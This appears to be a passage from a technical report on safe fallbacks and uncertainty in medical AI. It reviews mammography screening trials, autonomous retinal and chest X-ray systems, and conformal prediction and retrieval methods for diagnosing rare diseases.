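Most of these designs need a safe state to fall back on. A car that cannot interpret the road can slow down, pull over and wait, and the main drawback is usually a delay. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback, whether a simpler controller or a pilot, has to keep it flying.

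Even a car's safe stop depends on its software correctly identifying what has just happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misidentified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about six metres.

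Medical care often has no safe stopping point equivalent to a car pulling over at the roadside. A pump that delivers a painkiller can usually stop safely for a while, but one that delivers a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure cannot. Diagnostic software that gives no answer leaves the disease untreated, so a hospital needs an active fallback, such as another test. In the screening example, the fallback would also have to reach the three missed patients with the rare form, whom no monitor has flagged.

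## What clinical trials and device studies have shown

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a form of redundancy that long predates AI. Researchers have studied hundreds of thousands of women to test what happens when software takes over part of that reading. A few other devices, for eye disease and chest X-rays, work without a human reader.

### Two readers before any software

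In the Dutch breast screening programme, as in England, two radiologists judge each mammogram independently, and a disagreement leads to another look (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). In 2024 the programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 20,002 to hospital for more tests and found 6,303 cancers. Each year about 2,200 more women learn that they have breast cancer within two years of a negative result, so double reading misses roughly one cancer in four.

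An interval cancer is one that appears between two screening rounds. Some of these cancers grew after the mammogram or were invisible on it, but Gommers cites estimates that radiologists overlooked or misread 14% to 35% of them. These errors are joint failures of two human readers, which premise 4 assumes are rare. A screening programme can count interval cancers by waiting for them to appear, which is a large advantage over most uses of redundant components.

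### The Netherlands: a separate uncertainty score

A team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center studied whether AI could replace both readers when its confidence was high. Their paper, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), is a retrospective study of 41,469 examinations performed in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. These included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team set its thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

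The software gave each examination a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and an estimate of its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram regardless of the malignancy score. Otherwise, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. RSNA, the journal's publisher, gives the main results in its press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

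| | Double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it rated certain and 0.87 on the others. Cancer was about as common in both groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000, so the uncertainty score selected examinations on which the AI was reliable, not merely women at low risk. This is fairly direct evidence for premise 1.

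*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* compared eight uncertainty measures, some of them based on Monte Carlo dropout. The best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region, and measures that took little computation did at least as well as elaborate ones. Entropy is low when the probability is near 0 or 100%, so a limit on entropy works much like a pair of limits on the region's probability, with cases between them going to radiologists. An entropy limit cannot flag a cancer that the software confidently classifies as healthy tissue.

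The hybrid would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The patient, aged 52, had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her mammogram a malignancy score of 30 and classed that prediction as certain. One of her two radiologists also judged it normal, but the other disagreed, which led to her diagnosis.

The researchers also tested a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent only the highest malignancy scores to radiologists. To keep cancer detection and recalls at the usual level, radiologists then had to read 91.1% of examinations, compared with 61.9% under the uncertainty rule. Uncertainty estimates may not explain all of this difference, because the uncertainty rule also let the AI recall women on its own. The AI accounted for 19% of the women recalled, and the cancers found that way may have offset some that it missed among the women it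 cleared. According to AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications*, the researchers suggest that an optimised version would let the AI act alone only on low scores with high certainty, which would remove this offset.

The test half contained only about 180 cancers, all the data came from one screening unit using one manufacturer's machines, and the radiologists' decisions came from old records. Reading time may fall by less than 38%, because the remaining examinations are harder. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI's uncertainty was high. The team plans a prospective study that would run the software on new patients as they arrive.

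### Germany: two labels from a suspicion score

Vara, a German company, sells software that marks some mammograms as confidently normal and others as confidently suspicious. The idea comes from *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which describes the algorithm as acting "on the basis of its quantification of uncertainty". In practice, a result counted as confident if the suspicion score was below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Mammograms with scores in between went to the radiologist.

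Leibig and colleagues simulated the use of AI on past examinations, including some from two sites that had supplied no training data. At those sites the AI alone was worse than the average single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When the AI decided only the cases it classified with high confidence and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone, and the AI correctly dismissed 63% of examinations. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident label. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it left out those that both human readers had missed.

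*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of the software in routine use. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and 119 radiologists read their mammograms. Two radiologists still read every examination, including the nearly 60% that the AI tagged "normal" in the work list. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

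Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, which invalidated the original analysis plan. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that those read with and without the AI viewer matched on who had read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

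| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was higher with AI both before and after weighting, and the weighted increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). But the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the weighting, because recalls were higher with AI in the raw counts. The researchers ran many checks on the weighting, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none, but a weighted comparison is still weaker evidence than a randomized one.

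Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no one had read the examinations tagged normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This estimate leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because counting interval cancers takes two to three years of follow-up.

### Sweden: a randomised trial

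The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. It enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

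The AI therefore decided how many people looked at each mammogram, but at least one person always did. Radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start and its marks on suspicious regions after their own reading. They were told to recall women with an extra-high score unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the main outcome after two years of follow-up of 105,915 women.

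| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse, a margin the researchers fixed in advance. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase of 20% or more is unlikely. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That overstates the result, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

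The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the other 65 may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next round. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding these raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be overdiagnosed.

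The gain also varied by cancer type. AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram, although the difference could be due to chance.

MASAI used one version of one AI product with one maker's mammography machines, in a programme that recalls unusually few women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that Transpara 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% and 45.0%). A programme that buys the newer version would send a somewhat different set of women to a second reader than MASAI did.

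### Spain: mammograms that nobody reads

A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let the AI clear some women without a radiologist. Their paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), reports a paired trial that applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. Under standard reading, two radiologists assessed each examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software classed low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

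The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so the trial did not show non-inferiority on recall. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but mistakenly says the trial showed non-inferiority. At those rates, the strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

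Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast. Workload fell by a similar amount with both types of image.

A paired trial needs fewer women than a randomised one because it compares two strategies on the same cases. But it cannot compare the women's later outcomes under the two strategies, because each woman has had both readings and a cancer missed by one strategy may already have been found by the other.

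### Which studies tested uncertainty

All four projects appear in discussions of "confident" AI, but only the Dutch study used a separate estimate of how reliable the software's prediction was. The other three sorted women by how suspicious their mammograms looked.

| Study | What sorted the examinations | What the AI decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Uncertainty score, then malignancy score | Clearing or recalling women in 38% of examinations |
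| PRAIM | Two thresholds on suspicion scores | Nothing |
| MASAI | Risk score | Whether one or two radiologists read |
| Spain | Risk score | Clearing all women classed as low risk |

The distinction between risk and uncertainty scores is a matter of degree, since the Dutch measure is calculated from a probability. Still, a low risk score and a low uncertainty score support different decisions. With Leibig and colleagues' upper threshold, a very suspicious mammogram counts as a confident prediction, whereas MASAI sent the most suspicious mammograms to an extra reader. The trials in Sweden and Spain therefore show that sorting by risk can save work, but they do not show whether an uncertainty estimate would do this better.

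Sorting by risk also removes redundancy for the scans that the model scores as low risk. Suppose the screening programme in the running example used two radiologists, and its three confidently missed patients with the rare form all had very low risk scores. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would read their scans instead of two, and under the Spanish rule, none would. In PRAIM, two radiologists would still read the scans, but with a "normal" label attached.

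### What the radiologists contributed

Trials of a reading strategy test the software and the radiologists together, so the good results can't be credited to the software's score alone. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the AI rated extra-high risk. Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of false alarms to this, and consider it important that radiologists make the final decision. The increase in detection was also larger over the whole trial (29%) than in an early analysis of the first 80,000 women (20%), perhaps because the radiologists learned to work with the software.

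In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because in many cases a second radiologist was reading without AI and could have flagged the cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, or about one in 7,700.

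Radiologists also checked the "normal" examinations less thoroughly than they would have in two full readings. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a label. Faster reading is part of the intended benefit, but the radiologists' attention depended on the AI's output, so the two were no longer independent safeguards.

The Spanish trial most clearly separates the software's misses from those of radiologists using it. OncoDaily's article of the same title reports 252 cancers, of which 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by standard reading. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations that the AI had cleared with no human involved, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support and judged clear. Fewer than half of these misses therefore came from the software's solo decisions, and the net gain came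 from the examinations that people still read.

This evidence also bears on premise 4. For most women, MASAI in effect replaced the second radiologist with software, and one radiologist with the software did at least as well as two radiologists. The comparison of Transpara versions suggests that this is because the software's errors overlap only partly with those of radiologists. The software gave its top score to about 45% of interval cancers, although its makers calibrated that score to cover only about a tenth of all examinations. It remains unclear how much of the benefit came from the score, the marks or the change in the number of readers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the MASAI team is running the software on the control group's mammograms to find out.

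### Retinal screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, and many patients skip the yearly eye examination. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no background in eye care took the photographs. The software then gave one of three outputs: see an eye specialist, repeat the test in 12 months, or image quality insufficient. An independent centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

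Among the 819 people with a usable result, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%.

The third output is a form of abstention. Staff could retake the photographs and, if necessary, widen the pupils with eye drops, but the software still gave no answer for 33 of 852 people (3.9%). The main sensitivity figure excludes them. If the disease was as common among them as among the rest, about 8 of the 33 had it. Including them, sensitivity would be 87.9% if all 33 went on to see a specialist, and 84.0%, below the target, if none did.

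Refusing poor photographs is also narrower than estimating predictive uncertainty. It protects patients from a diagnosis based on an unreadable image, but the software accepted the images of all 25 people whose disease it missed and gave no indication that their results were uncertain.

The refusal rate can be much higher in ordinary clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses in Thailand using a different system, made by Google. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because the rooms were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images might have to travel to a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Abstaining was technically cautious, but it shifted the burden to patients who could least afford a day off work.

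Accuracy may not carry over to new patients either. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara et al., 2021) tested seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The companies took part on condition of anonymity, so a clinic cannot tell from the paper which product did badly.

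A small randomised trial tested whether AI could increase screening rates. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. With a difference this large, a test with imperfect sensitivity can still find more disease than a more accurate one. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 then saw an eye specialist.

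The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first AI system the FDA had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. At least two other autonomous retinal systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since reached the US market.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, so calling one normal is a broader claim than ruling out a single eye disease. Developers have responded by setting thresholds so cautiously that the software, which again abstains based on a risk score, reports only the most clearly normal images and leaves the rest to radiologists.

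Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, retrospectively ran X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals through a commercial AI product. Three thoracic radiologists supplied the reference readings. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the original radiology reports. The AI could have reported 120 normal X-rays on its own, 28% of the normal ones but only 7.8% of the total.

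Using software to clear normal X-rays saves more work where more patients are healthy. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings in a primary health care setting in Oulu, Finland* (2022) examined 9,579 X-rays and found that the software could correctly have cleared 17.7% of them. It wrongly cleared nine images with significant findings, most of them slight. But the researchers rechecked an image only when the software classified it as normal and the original report did not, so a tumour missed by both would have been counted as a correctly cleared image.

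An error rate also doesn't show how serious the misses are, because a missed collapsed lung counts the same as a missed old scar. In a later study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues set another AI product to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, 87.2%. At that setting, the AI made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. The AI was safer only at a stricter threshold, where it could clear fewer patients.

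In 2022, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark for autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays. The FDA had authorised no equivalent product by mid-2025. The published accuracy studies are retrospective, and none followed patients to see whether the lack of a radiologist's review harmed them.

### Grading the evidence

Each type of study answers a different question, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the next.

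| Type of study | What it can establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | How the software would have done on old cases, if people had acted as recorded | Dutch hybrid reading, Leibig and colleagues, chest X-rays |
| Silent prospective | Whether it works on current patients and equipment, with no effect on care | Google's mammography AI in England |
| Paired | What each strategy finds in the same patients | Spain |
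| Randomised | What the strategy changes once people respond to it | MASAI, retinal screening in young people |
| Patient outcomes | Whether fewer people become seriously ill or die | MASAI in part, through interval cancers |

PRAIM fits between the silent and randomised rows because radiologists acted on the AI's output but chose when to use it. The retinopathy trial was prospective and compared the software with a reference diagnosis in the same patients, but it did not test whether screening with the software prevented vision loss.

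*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* is a good argument for running a silent stage even when the retrospective data set is large. On 115,973 old mammograms from five English screening services, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. (Both figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.) When the researchers ran the system silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold. If the system had gone straight into use, the old threshold would have affected patients' care.

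Clinical evidence for uncertainty methods is still limited. In breast screening, the Dutch study's explicit uncertainty score has been tested only retrospectively. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on deferral was randomised, but it used written cases and no real uncertainty score. Refusal of poor images has passed a prospective trial and is in routine use. Only sorting by risk has been tested in a large randomised trial with follow-up for missed cancers.

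To find out whether an uncertainty score adds anything, researchers would need to randomise women between two AI strategies that send equal numbers of mammograms to radiologists, one choosing them by risk and the other by uncertainty. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. Two versions of the same software would probably differ by less than that, so a trial comparing them would have to be larger.

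## Rare conditions

Even a trial as large as MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, would include only about 50 women with a condition as uncommon as the rare form in the screening example. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* that there are more than 7,000 rare diseases. Each affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, but together they affect over 300 million, and a diagnosis takes four to eight years on average.

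### Three kinds of rarity

A classifier's training data may contain few cases of a rare condition, or none, or the condition may be an unlabelled form of a common disease. Different safeguards could detect the resulting errors in each situation.

| Situation | Example | What could notice the error | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training cases | A skin classifier learned one type of tumour from 20 images | Disagreement in an ensemble, or a conformal threshold for that tumour | The networks may agree, and too few cases may be left for calibration |
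| No training cases | A patient has a tumour that is not among the classifier's possible answers | A detector of unfamiliar images | The tumour may look like a familiar one |
| Rare form of a common disease | The three confidently missed patients in the screening example | A test that uses other evidence, such as a blood test | The test may miss the same form |

Conformal prediction cannot name a disease that was absent from training, because a prediction set can list only the classifier's own possible answers.

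### How an average hides a missed disease

Marginal coverage is an average over classes, weighted by how common each class is:

marginal coverage = Σ (share of cases in class y) × (coverage for class y)

Suppose one disease accounts for 1% of cases, and the prediction sets for patients who have it never include it. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 96% of all other patients, marginal coverage is still 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 95%. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, coverage would drop to 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 77%.

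A milder version of this occurs with medical images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall coverage met the target only because the prediction sets covered ordinary moles too often. Coverage was too low for the other six classes, including melanoma. In a separate experiment on tissue slides, the coverage guarantee failed when the researchers changed the proportion of images that contained a tumour.

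Class-conditional coverage is the same share computed separately among the cases of each true class. A 95% guarantee of this kind requires, for every diagnosis y,

P(set contains y | true diagnosis = y) ≥ 0.95

### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

Class-wise conformal prediction provides this guarantee by computing a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only the calibration patients who have it. For a new patient, the software compares the melanoma score with the melanoma threshold, the mole score with the mole threshold, and so on, so nobody has to know the true diagnosis in advance. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) uses the method to restore coverage of the less common class in a computer search for drug molecules.

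The difficulty is finding enough cases. With 19 calibration cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19. With 18 cases, the same formula gives 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states the general rule that if a class has fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases, where α is the chosen error rate, its threshold is infinite and the software must include that class in every prediction set.

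| Target coverage | Calibration cases needed | People to screen at 5 cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 18,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 198,000 |

These are bare minimums. With 19 cases, a hospital's actual coverage has a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of being below 90%. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* recommends about 100 cases per group for a stable threshold.

The screening programme has plenty of cases of the disease as a whole, so it could guarantee 95% coverage for "disease". But the sets could meet that guarantee and still miss 5 of the 100 patients, who could be the five with the rare form. The programme could instead ask pathologists to label the rare form in old records and calibrate on those cases, which would achieve 95% coverage for the rare form. However, three of the five patients with the rare form have scores close to zero, so a threshold that included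 95% of such patients would put "disease" in almost everyone's set. The software would then no longer be a useful screening test.

### Rare classes against short lists

A related problem arises when there are hundreds of classes and most of them are rare, which researchers call a long-tailed distribution. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied it with photographs of 1,081 plant species. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction gave sets of 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species the sets included the right answer half the time or less. Class-wise thresholds left no species that badly covered, but the average set then listed 780 species. (The count of 421 is rough, because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images.)

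Ding and colleagues propose dividing the model's probability for each class by the class's frequency. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% probability of a disease that makes up 40% of all cases, and a 3% probability of one that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 1.5 and 30, so the rare disease enters the set first. On the plant data, this adjustment cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180, and the average set grew only to 2.57 species.

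They also tried thresholds between the ordinary and the class-wise ones. Moving 1% of the way from the class-wise thresholds towards the ordinary one reduced the average prediction set from 780 species to 7.6. The guaranteed overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

Clustered conformal prediction pools classes with similar distributions of calibration scores and computes one threshold per cluster. This works for moderately rare classes, but a class with too few cases to place in a cluster gets a threshold computed from all the calibration cases, the same one that gave it poor coverage without clustering. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, found that at a 95% target every class in their data got this shared threshold. Their own method adds a penalty when a common class ranks low among the model's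 answers, which leaves more room for rare classes in the prediction sets. With one type of score, it reduced the average gap between class coverage and the target from 19 to 16 percentage points but more than doubled the size of the sets. With another, it achieved a similar reduction with almost no increase in set size.

Label-weighted conformal prediction (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026, *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*) gives every class the same total weight in calibration. Suppose three diseases have 900, 90 and 10 calibration cases. Each disease gets a third of the weight, so one case of the rarest counts for 3.3% of the total and one case of the most common for 0.04%. The method then subtracts the largest weight of any single case from the allowed error rate, which here falls from 5% to 1.7%. Leaving out even one rare case would exceed that limit, so the threshold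 has to be high enough to include all ten.

The resulting guarantee is for macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage for each class, so coverage for an individual class can still fall below the target. With 330 plant species and a 95% target, the sets could miss 16 species every time and still meet the target if they always covered the rest.

| Study | Classes | Target | Ordinary sets | Class-wise sets | Proposed method |
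|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 1,081 plant species | 90% | 1.57 | 780 | 2.57 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 330 plant species | 95% | 5.9 | 263 | 4.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 kinds of object and animal | 90% | 15 | 943 | 38 |

The last three columns give the average number of answers in a set. Label-weighted sets can be smaller than ordinary ones because the method also divides by how common each class is. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out species with too few test images, so their results do not cover the rarest plants.

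All these methods need at least a few calibration cases from a class to learn anything about it. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for classes that have none, using the numbers in the network's last layer, which indicate how many similar classes compete with each one. On 300 photograph classes that had no calibration cases, the method raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) with sets of the same average size. It made no difference on a data set of plants and animals, and it gives no guarantee for any single class. The network must also have been trained on the class.

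None of these four studies used medical data. Medical image classifiers often have only a few classes, so covering the rare ones gives the doctor sets that mix harmless and malignant diagnoses rather than long lists. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin lesion classes into benign and malignant, most of the sets at high coverage contained both, which doesn't help a doctor decide on treatment.

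### How many cases a test needs

Checking that a system works for a rare condition takes more cases than calibrating it. If a classifier misses 5% of patients with the condition, it has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of detecting 59 in a row. So 59 cases without a miss are enough to claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. At 5 cases per 10,000 people, the screening programme would have to examine about 118,000 people to find 59 cases, and establish the true diagnosis of everyone it cleared.

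One miss raises the requirement to 93 cases, or 186,000 people. A good classifier can easily fail the test that allows no misses, since one that misses only 1% of these patients has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59. For a disease that affects one person in a million, 59 cases would be every patient in a country of 59 million.

Small numbers of test cases also make it hard to compare methods. Octadion and colleagues gave an idealised method access to the test answers and found that even that method could not show an improvement for the worst-covered class when classes had fewer than about 35 test cases each. A study that finds no benefit for rare classes may therefore have too few cases to detect one.

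Calibration and testing need separate cases, so a programme that wanted 19 for calibration and 59 for testing would need 78, from about 156,000 people, before it had any for training. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that many cases should use them for calibration at all, or to improve the classifier instead.

### Why ensembles agree on the wrong answer

Suppose a training set of 10,000 scans includes five of the rare form, and all five show calcium deposits. Every network in an ensemble may learn to rely on the deposits, whatever its starting weights, and all of them will then classify a patient whose tumour has none as healthy with high confidence. Training does little to prevent this, because getting all five scans wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Training each network on a different random resample also helps little, because although about 99% of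 resamples would include at least one of the five scans, none would include any other example of the rare form.

Language models provide indirect evidence of such shared failures. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave eight small open models the recorded findings of real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a diagnosis. The sample included 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. Each model's first answer was right for between 0.7% and 4.6% of these patients. Those percentages add up to about 21%, so all eight models were wrong about at least 79% of the patients, even if no two were right about the same one. The study doesn't report how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

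Abstention cannot rescue a model that is so rarely right. A model that is right about 46 of 1,000 patients and answers only 100 can be right about at most 46% of those it answers, however good its uncertainty score is. In general,

accuracy on answered cases ≤ (share of all cases it gets right) / (share it answers)

The uncertainty scores were sometimes poor as well. For one of the larger models in this group, the average token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but only 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. A system that withheld its least probable answers on ultra-rare diseases would therefore have tended to keep the wrong ones.

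### Diseases missing from the list

If a disease was absent from the training data, the best a model can do is flag the case as unfamiliar. In the imaging tests described earlier, even the best detector reacted mostly to changes of scanner or hospital, so there is little reason to expect it to flag a new disease reliably.

Part of the difficulty, according to Jiang and colleagues, is that a program needs one score for whether its top answer is right and another for whether the right answer is on its list at all. Suppose the program rates from 0 to 100 how well each disease fits a patient's findings. One patient's two best matches score 90 and 88, and another's score 12 and 4. The larger gap for the second patient suggests that the top match is correct, but the low scores suggest that neither disease fits.

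One study tested ways to detect when a disease name in a medical article has no correct match in the standard vocabulary that software is using. Removing a quarter of the vocabulary left 26% of the names without a correct match. With one matching program, comparing the top score with the other candidates' scores detected these names with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66. Adjusting the top score for the rarity of the words in the name raised the AUROC to about 0.77. That is useful but far from reliable, and matching names is easier than diagnosing patients.

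Guarantees on error rates also weaken for unseen diseases. Jiang and colleagues set a limit on the error rate using patients with some diseases, then tested it on patients with others. The error rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 44% of random splits, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 23% when the same diseases could appear in both groups.

### Language models and retrieval

Retrieval systems look up similar cases or disease descriptions instead of relying only on what a model learned in training. Jiang and colleagues built one that compares a patient's findings with published profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings.

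| System | Right first answer, less rare diseases | Right first answer, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7% to 41% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Retrieval from disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The retrieval system loses much less accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, but its 25.6% is uncertain. Many of the profiles came partly from the same publications as the patients' records. The figure was 49.4% before the researchers removed findings that only a patient's own publication supported, and 5.2% under their strictest correction. It averaged 23% on three independent groups of patients, but ranged from 0% to 54%.

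When the system answered only for the 10% of ultra-rare patients with the clearest gap between the top two diseases, it was right 81% of the time. Under the strictest correction, that figure also fell sharply, to 12%. None of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified for an answer, so the system would offer least to people at their first appointment. Certifying 80% accuracy for the patients it answered for would take about 26,600 patients, because the measured accuracy is so close to 80%.

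Nobody has yet realized the potential of combining the two approaches. At least one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the retrieval system was right for 39% of ultra-rare patients, but a trained rule for choosing between them gained only 0.2 percentage points over retrieval alone. A language model that only reorders retrieved diseases can't find a diagnosis that is missing from the list. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), the right diagnosis was missing from the 30 retrieved candidates for 340 patients (30% of the total). A different retrieval tool put the right diagnosis in its top 30 for 183 of those 340, which suggests that adding a second tool with different gaps may help more than using a better model with the same retrieval tool.

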